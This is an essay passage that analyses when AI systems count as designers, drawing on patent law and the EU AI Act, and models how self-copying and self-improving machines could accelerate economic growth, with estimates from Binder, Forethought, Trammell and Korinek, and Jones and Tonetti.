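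The sixth patent covered the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. An NIH patient study revealed that effect in July 1985, and the majority sent the case back so the lower court could determine whether the company's scientists had thought of it before then. Judge Lourie dissented on this point, arguing that the rise in T-cells was an inevitable result of the treatment. He said the majority's approach was like calling aspirin's pain relief and the mechanism behind it separate inventions.

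The same disagreement could arise over the arm. Suppose the plastic gear also turns out to make the arm quieter. Lourie would credit whoever designed the gear with the quieter arm as well, while the majority would ask whether anyone had the quietness in mind. That is awkward to ask about an AI system, so Lourie's approach is easier to use here, whatever its merits in law.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) now applies the ordinary standard of conception to inventions that people make with AI. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew guidance from February 2024 that had borrowed a test for deciding who counts as a joint inventor. The office reasoned that AI systems can't be joint inventors because only people can be inventors. It classes AI with laboratory equipment and research databases, as a tool that may "generate ideas" for the person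 who conceives the invention. That person must be able to describe the invention in detail. Rich and Borella (2025), both patent lawyers, say that the underlying law did not change and that the new director wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

Under these rules, the answer can never be that the AI designed it. The closest possible finding is that no person conceived the invention, which would leave the arm without an inventor. That finding would be useful evidence about who designed the arm, but patent records won't supply much evidence of this kind, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Patents also cover only what is new and not obvious. A change to cheaper screws might not qualify, even though somebody still has to work out that the screws will hold.

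### Rules written by people

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes AI from ordinary software. To count as AI, a system must be able to infer how to produce its outputs. Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the act, excludes systems that automatically carry out operations based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". This distinction looks close to the one between automation in the narrow sense and a machine that works out its own methods. The definition covers the AI that redrew the elbow but not software that picks the cheapest item from the engineers' list of approved parts.

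Other cases are less clear. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count a medical expert system as AI even though doctors supplied its knowledge, because it reasons from that knowledge to a conclusion. A chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules does not count. Neither does some software that learns from data, such as a model that speeds up a weather simulation or one that predicts the traffic on a satellite link. Many years of use is one sign that a system falls outside the definition, regardless of who wrote its rules.

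Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised the draft for having no obvious logic behind its examples and for magnifying the recital's existing contradiction about human rules. That criticism seems fair. The European Commission itself says the guidelines are not binding and that no one can automatically determine which systems qualify.

Even a perfectly consistent version of the act's definition of AI would be the wrong test for design. A spam filter that learns from labelled emails is AI under the act because no person wrote its rules, but it designs nothing. Conversely, engineers could write every line of a program that tries out combinations of gears, and it might return a gearbox that none of them had thought of.

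### Approval without understanding

The engineer's signature on the arm may not mean that the engineer checked the design closely. If there were 400 drawings and the engineer had four hours, each drawing got an average of 36 seconds. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the engineer still counts as a person with the authority to refuse. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent meaningless approvals. The temptation to sign quickly will probably grow. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck in AI development if its staff can't review code as fast as its models write it, and any company in that position has a reason to hurry its reviewers.

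Patent law is stricter about this than the engineering scales. An engineer who can't describe how the new elbow works has not conceived it, even if they signed off on it. The USPTO guidance also repeats the rule that someone who recognises a new plant and propagates it is not its inventor unless they also contributed to creating it. An engineer who sees that the AI's elbow is good and orders the factory to make it is in a similar position.

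Understanding the drawings would make the engineer's approval more valuable, but approving them would still not be designing. A university examiner may understand a thesis thoroughly without having written any of it. Whether the engineer contributed to the elbow is therefore a separate question from whether they could have stopped a bad one. To test the second, the company could ask the engineer to explain why a single casting is strong enough, or include a drawing with a known fault and see whether the engineer refuses to sign it. Counting refusals is less informative, because an engineer who never refuses may just be receiving good drawings.

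### Detailed briefs, search spaces and scores

A brief can turn into a design in small steps. "Make it 20% cheaper" could become "make it 20% cheaper by merging the elbow castings", and then "cast the elbow in one piece, with walls four millimetres thick, following the attached drawing". By the last version, the AI is only carrying out the design. A reasonable place to draw the line, taken from patent law, is the point where the remaining work requires only ordinary skill.

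Under the Federal Circuit's other requirement, managers who only set a goal are not the designers, because a goal is not a particular solution, however easy it is to reach. This requirement matters because ordinary skill changes. If every manufacturer had software that could turn "20% cheaper" into finished drawings overnight, someone might argue that the managers were the designers because meeting their request took only ordinary skill. For comparisons over time, it would also be sensible to fix ordinary skill at what human engineers could do routinely. Otherwise, design by machines would stop counting as design as soon as it became common.

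People can also limit the answer by fixing the options. Suppose engineers give a program ten motors, ten gearboxes and ten casings for an arm, and it checks all 1,000 combinations. The engineers have more or less described every possible arm, and the program has selected one. If they instead divide the elbow into 1,000 small blocks and let the program decide which are solid and which are empty, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible elbows, or about 10³⁰¹. The engineers fixed these options too, but they can't have had any particular elbow in mind.

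One way to measure the difference is to count the yes-or-no choices the program has to make, about 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. This measure is crude, because many of those elbows would be useless or practically identical, and because it doesn't account for how hard it is to find a good one.

*Can Machines Design?* (Hein and Condat, 2018) uses two terms from creativity research that help here. Exploratory creativity is searching a space under given rules, as when a program finds a better elbow among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. A program that drops the assumption that the arm needs an elbow shows transformational creativity, because it changes the rules and so the space being searched.

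Hein and Condat sketch a machine that would do both. One part would produce designs under the current rules. Another would look for a proof that changing the rules or the machine's own program would raise its score, and would make the change once it had the proof. They had not built it, but the idea shows why fixing the space matters. A machine that can only explore the space still depends on people whenever it needs a new kind of answer, even if it designs everything within that space.

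Choosing the measure of success is part of directing a project rather than designing it. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the rules for scoring the results, but the agents did the designing, because they proposed the hypotheses and devised every experiment.

Writing a score exact enough to settle the answer does not make someone the designer of the result, because determining an answer is different from finding it. For example, 8,051 has only one pair of prime factors, but a person can write down that number without having found that the factors are 83 and 97.

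A loose score causes a different problem. The AI could make the arm 20 percent cheaper by giving it a gear that wears out in two years instead of ten. If the managers never said how long the arm should last, the AI has in effect decided that part of the direction for them.

### Goals that AI advice has shaped

The managers may have gotten the 20 percent target from another AI system. Perhaps they asked it what to do about falling sales, it recommended a cheaper arm over a stronger one, and they passed the recommendation on as an instruction. If we looked only at the instruction, we would conclude that people had chosen the direction.

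A person who receives advice can still make the choice. A passenger who asks a self-driving car to suggest a restaurant still decides whether to go there. Whether the managers chose the goal depends partly on whether the AI gave them several options with reasons for each or only one, and on whether they could independently check what it told them about customers. If they would have approved a stronger arm just as readily had the AI recommended one, then the AI effectively chose the goal. In that case the managers have again approved something without understanding it, this time a goal instead of a design. This is harder to detect because there may be no faulty drawing for anyone to catch.

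### Is it only a matter of degree?

In all these cases, one could object that there is no real line between following a plan and making one, since machines have always worked out some details and people always contribute something. The people who devised the tests admit as much. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the 25 percent threshold "pretty arbitrary", and the USPTO describes inventorship as "highly fact intensive". An AI that designs an elbow relies on centuries of human work on gears and metals, but so does a human engineer, and we usually still credit the engineer with the design.

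The objection is right that there is no sharp line, but we can often rank cases without one. The table lists five arrangements for the robot company, from the least design done by machines to the most.

| Arrangement | Who supplied the method? | Effect on improvement if the engineers leave | Did a person conceive the change? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots build from engineers' drawings, unattended | Engineers | Stops | Yes | Nobody during the run |
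| Software picks from engineers' list of savings | Mostly engineers | Stops when the list runs out | Yes | Engineers |
| AI and an engineer rework the elbow together | Both | Slows a lot | Partly | The engineer |
| AI redraws the elbow and an engineer signs | AI | Slows a little | No | The engineer |
| AI also decides that the next robot should be cheaper | AI | Slows a little | No | Managers |

The effects of removing the engineers are guesses, and the fourth arrangement assumes that the engineer contributed nothing before signing. Still, the columns on method, removal and conception give roughly the same order, even though the three tests have quite different purposes. That is some reason to think they reflect a real difference. The levels of automation in the last column don't follow this order at all, which is their weakness as a test of who did the designing. Recital 12 would at most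 separate the first two rows from the rest.

The objection is stronger against percentages. Suppose £1,500 of the £2,000 saving came from the AI's new elbow and £500 from an engineer's idea for cheaper paint. The AI did 75 percent of the designing if we count money. If we count drawings, and the elbow needed 38 new ones and the paint two, it did 95 percent. The removal test might give a third figure, and the shares for people and machines wouldn't have to add up to 100. A claim that AI did some percentage of a design therefore means little until we know what its author counted.

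## How does growth differ when machines copy themselves and when they improve themselves?

Machines that only copy themselves can multiply very fast, but at a constant percentage rate, and redesign can raise that rate. For example, if an AI system cuts the cost of a robot arm from £10,000 to £8,000, a company gets five arms for the £40,000 that used to buy four. If the arms also build new arms, the saving compounds, because the larger batch builds the next one.

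### Copying with and without workers

Suppose a workshop has 100 workers and 50 machines. Each machine needs an operator and builds half a machine a year. After a year there are 75 machines, and during the second year the number passes 100. Output then stops growing, because nobody is free to run the 101st machine. After that, new machines are useful only as replacements for worn-out ones.

Most economies are less rigid than this, since a worker with two machines usually produces somewhat more than a worker with one. If capital's share of income is about a third, doubling the number of machines per worker raises output by about 26 percent (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). But twice as many machines also wear out each year, so replacing them eventually takes up all the investment. According to Trammell and Korinek, this is why rich economies have relied on technology that makes workers more productive.

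If machines replace the workers, output becomes

Y = A × K

where K is the number of machines and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose the owners reinvest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year. Then

dK/dt = (sA − d) × K

and the number of machines grows exponentially at the rate sA − d. If A is 1, the owners reinvest 80 percent and 10 percent of the machines wear out, the rate is 0.7 and the number doubles in about a year (ln 2 ÷ 0.7). If the owners reinvest only 20 percent, the rate is 0.1 and doubling takes seven years.

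Machines that copy themselves can keep multiplying without anyone inventing anything, as in NASA's lunar factory. They also don't have to be good at everything people do. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines able to make more machines could multiply rapidly while consumer services still depended on human workers.

### The fastest an economy can copy itself

In a real economy, no single machine builds itself. Making steel requires machinery, making machinery requires steel, and both require electricity. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine with a stored description, also worked out the maximum rate at which such an economy can grow.

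A simple example is an economy with only two jobs, making steel and building machines. In a year, one machine can either make enough steel for one new machine or build one new machine from that steel. With 100 machines, the best plan is to put 50 on each job, which produces 50 new machines, or 50 percent growth. If 80 machines made steel and 20 built machines, there would be only 20 new machines and most of the steel would go unused. The von Neumann growth rate is the rate an economy can sustain when it has the best mix of industries and reinvests everything.

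With hundreds of industries, the calculation looks for the highest growth rate g for which some list of outputs x satisfies

x = (M + D + gB)x

M is the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, D is the equipment it has to replace each year, and B is the equipment it needs to start producing. Whatever output remains after industries use up materials and replace worn-out equipment goes into growth.

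In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), applied this method to US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He assumed that AI and robots do all the work, production methods stay as they were in 2017, and no further technology is developed. On those assumptions, output could double roughly every year. If the owners reinvested only half of it, doubling would take 20 months.

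He measures physical output instead of GDP, because the prices needed to calculate GDP would change drastically. Growth would differ from today's mainly because of reinvestment. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories makes little sense without people to staff them.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's more technical series, uses 398 industries and shows how the estimate changes as he adds complications. The doubling times below are in months, converted here from annual growth rates.

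| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Round-the-clock shifts | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Also delays in building | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Also some consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall between the last two columns, since robots don't need shifts but cutting tools still wear out and equipment still has to cool. The robots themselves add little to the doubling time, because a $30,000 body that replaced $30-an-hour labour day and night would pay for itself in about six weeks. The delays are an average of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and a later instalment found that estimating them industry by industry made little difference.

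This estimate is a maximum in that it assumes the economy already has the ideal mix of industries, with machinery making up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent now, and construction making up 20 percent, compared with 5. But it is conservative in assuming 2017 production methods, which suit human workers. A mining company's purchases in the tables include lunches, offices and vehicles with driver's cabs, which robots wouldn't need.

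Even if suitable AI arrived tomorrow, today's economy would take time to reach the ideal mix, so we shouldn't expect output to double within the following year. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought also estimates the first doubling time for robots at roughly a year, using two simpler methods. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

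One method divides the value of the equipment in US factories by the value those factories add each year. In 2022 the figures were about $5.4 trillion and $2.6 trillion, so the equipment could produce its own value in about two years. Forethought shortens this estimate to a year or less, mainly because AI might run the factories two to four times as productively as people do.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the most productive workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories in weeks, at great expense, so Forethought raises the estimate to one or two years. It then lowers the estimate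 to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's present cost.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Forethought thanks him for suggesting the factory method, so the two estimates are not independent. They also rest on different assumptions. Binder gets close to a year without assuming any improvement in how well factories run, while Forethought needs such an improvement to get from two years to one. Forethought's factory method also counts only the equipment inside factories, whereas Binder includes the mines, power stations and roads that supply them. I think Binder's calculation is better for pure copying, though Forethought's is a useful check that his isn't off by a factor of ten.

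### Could the economy really double every year?

Chips are probably the most serious problem. In the LessWrong discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that the world might struggle to double production of the most advanced chips every year, because the industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long delivery times by building more capacity. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his tables might hide a bottleneck within a larger industry.

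The lunar factory's dependence on imported chips is a reason to take this seriously. Binder's data might not reveal such a problem, because the figures for how much equipment each industry needs are averages for about 70 broad groups of industries. A chip plant may need far more equipment per dollar of output than a factory that assembles circuit boards, but the calculation uses the same figure for both.

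Computing could also cost more than Binder assumes. His central estimate depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. He writes in his essay that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his own series it lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25 for plants that run as they do now. That is a large change, though growth would still be extraordinarily fast.

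Raw materials other than oil have a fairly small effect on growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar power with four hours of battery storage, would raise the economy's doubling time from 11 months to 17 or 18. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. In his most pessimistic case, every kind of mining, including oil and gas, needs 20 times as much equipment, and the economy still doubles in about four years.

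At the maximum growth rate, the economy makes hardly any consumer goods. It makes machines, metals and factories, which are used to make more of the same. This answers another reader, who asked who would buy the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Binder thinks rivalry would keep owners investing. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years.

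I find this reply only partly convincing. It shows that growth doesn't require shoppers, but governments and companies would still have to want that many factories. Binder calculated what an automated economy could do, not what its owners would choose. All the figures also depend on machines being able to do every job in production, and any job left to people could slow growth.

### What redesign adds

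With a fixed design, each machine also needs the same amount of energy and materials however large the economy becomes. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would match all of that sunlight after about 12 doublings, or about 12 years.

A milder constraint might not matter until much later. Suppose land and minerals account for 5 percent of the value of production and machines can partly make up for a shortage of them. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by 93 percent instead of 100 (2^0.95 ≈ 1.93). With the earlier figures for reinvestment and wear, the number of machines could double 60 times before replacing them took up all the investment. The effect of a scarce resource therefore depends mainly on how well machines can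 make up for the shortage.

Redesign can help with that. NASA's team, for example, cut its lunar factory from 84 elements to 18. Redesign can also make machines quicker to build. If a new design makes them twice as easy to build, A and the growth rate both double, ignoring wear. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

People could do this redesigning. Suppose human engineers made machines 2 percent quicker to build each year, starting from a doubling time of one year. Growth would accelerate, but the first 12 doublings would still take about 10.8 years instead of 12. Designs would have to improve much faster for the economy's growth to accelerate substantially before it ran into physical limits. This is the main reason to ask what happens when the growing stock of machines also does the research.

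### The idea equation

Economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

where A is now the level of technology in general and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year, and if it is 0.5, they make only 41 percent more. The exponent φ (phi) shows how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they help and negative if they mostly use up the easy ideas.

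Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, technology's growth rate falls as technology advances. Keeping the rate constant takes ever more research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for λ/(1−φ) in the economy as a whole, which means research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology.

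Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, H. If A is the efficiency of the software, a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then R = A × H, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate = H^λ × A^(λ+φ−1)

This rises with A only if λ + φ is greater than 1. If φ is below 1, we can write the same condition as

λ/(1−φ) > 1

For example, if λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.75, the ratio is 2, and each doubling of software efficiency makes the next stage of progress about 19 percent faster. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0, the ratio is 0.5, and each doubling makes progress about 29 percent slower. The AI in the second example still designs all its successors without human help, but its improvements don't add enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of finding further ones.

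Good assumed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't follow, because ideas may become harder to find or another input may run short. They distinguish full automation of AI research from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more people or chips.

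Whether the ratio exceeds 1 depends on the field. The estimate for the whole economy is one third, far below 1. For semiconductors, Trammell and Korinek give about 5, because chips have improved about five times as fast as the industry's research workforce has grown. For AI software, they report evidence of a ratio somewhat above 1. But that ratio is calculated as if researchers produced all the progress, and AI companies have also been using far more computing power for experiments. If the experiments produced much of the progress, extra AI researchers on the same chips would achieve less than the ratio implies.

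Another problem is that the equation treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It proposes separating efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Greater efficiency is like hiring more of the same researchers, which would not complete any tasks that need a better one.

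Some research may also have to be done one step at a time, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Trammell and Korinek consider a model in which this limits how fast technology can grow, however many researchers there are. Automating research would then bring growth to that limit sooner without raising it. They also suggest that progress might need information from factories and customers, which would accumulate only as fast as the economy grew.

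Cunningham and colleagues have estimated how close AI development is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9 percent, though that figure appears to be rising. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact gap, but it suggests that AI can speed up its own development noticeably without yet passing the threshold.

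### Why the threshold falls when machines build machines

So far we have assumed a fixed stock of chips. If machines also build more machines, better technology helps research in another way, by adding machines that can contribute to it. Better technology raises output, some of that output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again.

Suppose output is A × K^α, where α (alpha) shows how much extra output extra machines bring. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent directly. If the number of machines keeps up with output, there are then 1 percent more machines, which add α percent to output, which leads to another α percent more machines, and so on. The total is

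1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α)

percent. If research effort grows in line with the number of machines, it rises by 1/(1 − α) percent for each 1 percent improvement, instead of 1 percent. The condition for acceleration becomes

λ/(1−φ) > 1 − α

When people still do most of the production work and α is one third, the threshold falls from 1 to about 0.67. If machines do nearly all of it and natural resources account for the remaining 5 percent, α is 0.95 and the threshold falls to 0.05. Even the estimate of one third for the whole economy is well above this threshold. If α is 1, as in Y = A × K, any positive value is enough.

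Automating research and production together could therefore have a much larger effect than automating research alone. With a ratio of one third, Trammell and Korinek find that automated research by itself would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew 1 percent a year, long-run growth would rise from 0.33 percent to 0.5 percent. Progress could be faster for a while first, as more chips went into research. In the earlier *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave three reasons why growth might become about ten times faster, one of which was a workforce that can expand with output. They weighed these against nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production.

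*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the reasoning to several kinds of research that help one another. Better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

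In one simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of research elsewhere is enough to produce a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the date at which output in the model becomes infinite. The same study also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

A simplified case with two fields shows how 5 percent could matter. Suppose the ratio λ/(1−φ) is 0.8 for software and 5 for chips, and AI does all the software research and 5 percent of the chip research. If better software and better chips both add to the number of AI researchers, the condition is

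0.8 + (0.05 × 5) = 1.05 > 1

Software research alone would slow down, but the small contribution from chip research raises the total above the threshold. The software figure is invented, and the sum assumes that better chips quickly replace old ones. If the software ratio were 0.7, the total would be 0.95 and growth would slow, so small errors in these estimates can reverse the prediction.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three changes would be enough on its own to accelerate AI progress. It gives roughly 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for greater chip production. These are judgements rather than measurements, but the ranking shows why physical production matters even to people mainly interested in AI research.

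### Ten doublings

Suppose a stock of robots takes a year to double. If the design never changes, every later doubling also takes a year, so after ten years there are 1,024 times as many robots.

If the robots keep improving their design so that each doubling is 10 percent quicker than the last, the second takes 0.9 years and the third 0.81. The time for n doublings is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1) = (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

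which is about 6.5 years for ten. However large n becomes, the total never reaches ten years, so the number of robots would become infinite at year ten. If the company had started with 1,000 robots weighing a tonne each, they would outweigh the Earth about five days before then. The model must break down well before year ten, so nobody should treat that date as a forecast.

Gains could also shrink with each doubling. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second is 10 percent quicker, the third is 5 percent quicker than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. The doubling time then settles near 0.81 years, and the first ten doublings take about 8.5 years. After that, growth is practically exponential, but faster than at the start.

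| Number of doublings | Robots, as a multiple of the original number | Fixed design (years) | Each doubling 10% quicker (years) | Gains halve each time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 20.0 | 8.8 | 16.6 |
| 50 | About 1,000 trillion | 50.0 | 9.9 | 41.0 |

After five doublings, the two kinds of improvement differ by less than four months. An observer would find it hard to tell which path the robots were on, especially if a strike or a shortage had delayed a doubling. Checking whether each redesign brought as large a gain as the one before would be more informative.

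Gains could also shrink more slowly, for example from 10 percent to 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent. The doubling time would then keep falling towards zero, but halving it would take more than 500 doublings. Although growth would in theory accelerate forever, in practice it would look almost exactly like the growth of machines that only copy themselves.

Forethought estimates how large the gains might be from records showing that, in many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time production doubles. It expects robots to double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles. For the economy as a whole, it expects about three doublings. If the gains came evenly, with three doublings each one would take about 21 percent less time than the last, and the series would reach its limit in under five years. With five, each would take 13 percent less time,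 and the limit would come at almost eight years. The 10 percent in the example is therefore a little below Forethought's range.

Those records come from industries in which people did the designing, often with growing research budgets and technology from other fields. The same percentages might not hold if production doubled every year instead of every decade or so, because there would be much less time to learn from each generation of machines. AI that could do years of engineering in weeks might make up for that, but it would still have to wait for a bearing to wear out to learn how long it lasts.

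Biology gives some idea of how fast redesigned machines might eventually copy themselves. Forethought notes that rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and a bacterium that can double in less than ten minutes. These examples show that physical things can copy themselves that quickly, but none of these organisms has to make steel or chips. In the example with 10 percent gains, the robots would not match the rats' doubling time until about the 22nd doubling, when there would be millions of times as many robots as at the start.

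## What happens if humans still choose the direction?

Suppose an AI company lets its systems design and train their own successors, but people still choose what each successor should be good at and judge whether it is good enough to use. The people may slow the process because they won't speed up with each generation as the systems might. How much they slow it depends mainly on their share of the work and whether anything else can make up for a shortage of human work.

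### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If people do a share h of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and machines do the rest s times as fast as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose developing a new model takes 100 days, and humans spend five of them choosing the direction and judging the results. If AI does the other 95 days' work ten times faster, that work takes 9.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5, making it about 6.9 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the five days of human work would remain, so the project could be at most 20 times faster.

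| Human share of the work | Machines 2× faster | Machines 10× faster | Machines 100× faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

People could save some time by planning the next project while the machines work on the current one. If the machines were ten times faster, the company would finish a project every 9.5 days instead of every 14.5. But people would have to choose each direction before seeing the latest results, and the company still couldn't finish more than one project every five days, however fast the machines were.

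A 20-fold speed-up would fit 20 years of research into one year, but it happens only once. If ideas keep getting harder to find and people can't work any faster, progress will eventually slow down again, however many machines the company adds.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Economists have applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. Aghion and colleagues argued that growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Choosing a direction may be an example. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

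Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Their model combines many tasks into output, much like the equation in the first section, with an elasticity of substitution ε of 0.3. At that value, doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", largely determine output. Firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at the task faster than people would have.

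To show how strong the weak links are, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share c of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − c))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 0.9 percent. If unlimited AI did all office and other mental work, an estimated third of GDP, output would rise by about 19 percent. That second figure depends heavily on ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The increase would be 50 percent if ε were 0.5, and output would more than triple if ε were 0.75.

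History gives the argument some support. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary of Jones's work by the managing editor of the journal that published it, repeats his observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. This is good evidence that a vast improvement in one input need not speed up growth, but much weaker evidence about machines that might eventually supply nearly all the inputs. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth could explode once machines had taken over the last weak links.

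To forecast when that might happen, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate which ones machines were doing in which years. In private business, the share done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. They mainly estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. When they halved the estimated rate of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 percentage points.

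They simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving at the pace they have in private business since 1950. Growth then rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

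These figures come from a March 2026 draft marked as subject to change. In a talk that May, Jones gave a revised figure of 13 percent for growth in 2040 in the faster future. That simulation also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the real rate, so it is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

If 3 percent of tasks stay human for good, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. In the slower future, however, growth statistics would look the same for the next 75 years with or without permanent human tasks.

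One weakness of the model is its assumption that a single stock of ideas improves every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms would have strong reason to aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Coey adds that the model can't represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the simpler objection that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, whereas Jones's assumptions imply the 2040s or later. The post attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this gap. That seems right, since both sides expect people to hold growth back as long as their labour is needed, and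 they disagree about how long that will be.

### Can freed workers do the remaining tasks?

Another reply is that workers freed by automation can move to the remaining tasks, as they did in the kettle factory in the first section. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He thinks machines will probably be able to do the last task too by then.

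Binder's figure is the same as Amdahl's limit because in both cases people spend all their time on work that used to take 5 percent of it. Binder doesn't dispute the arithmetic of Amdahl's law, but he thinks a ceiling of 20 times today's output leaves plenty of room for an industrial explosion.

An example with 20 equally important tasks shows how much the movement of workers matters. People do all 20 at first, then machines take over 19 of them and can do unlimited amounts of each. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

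| | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers all do the last task |
|---|---|---|
| No substitution between tasks (ε = 0) | 1 | 20 |
| Jones and Tonetti's value (ε = 0.3) | 3.6 | 72 |

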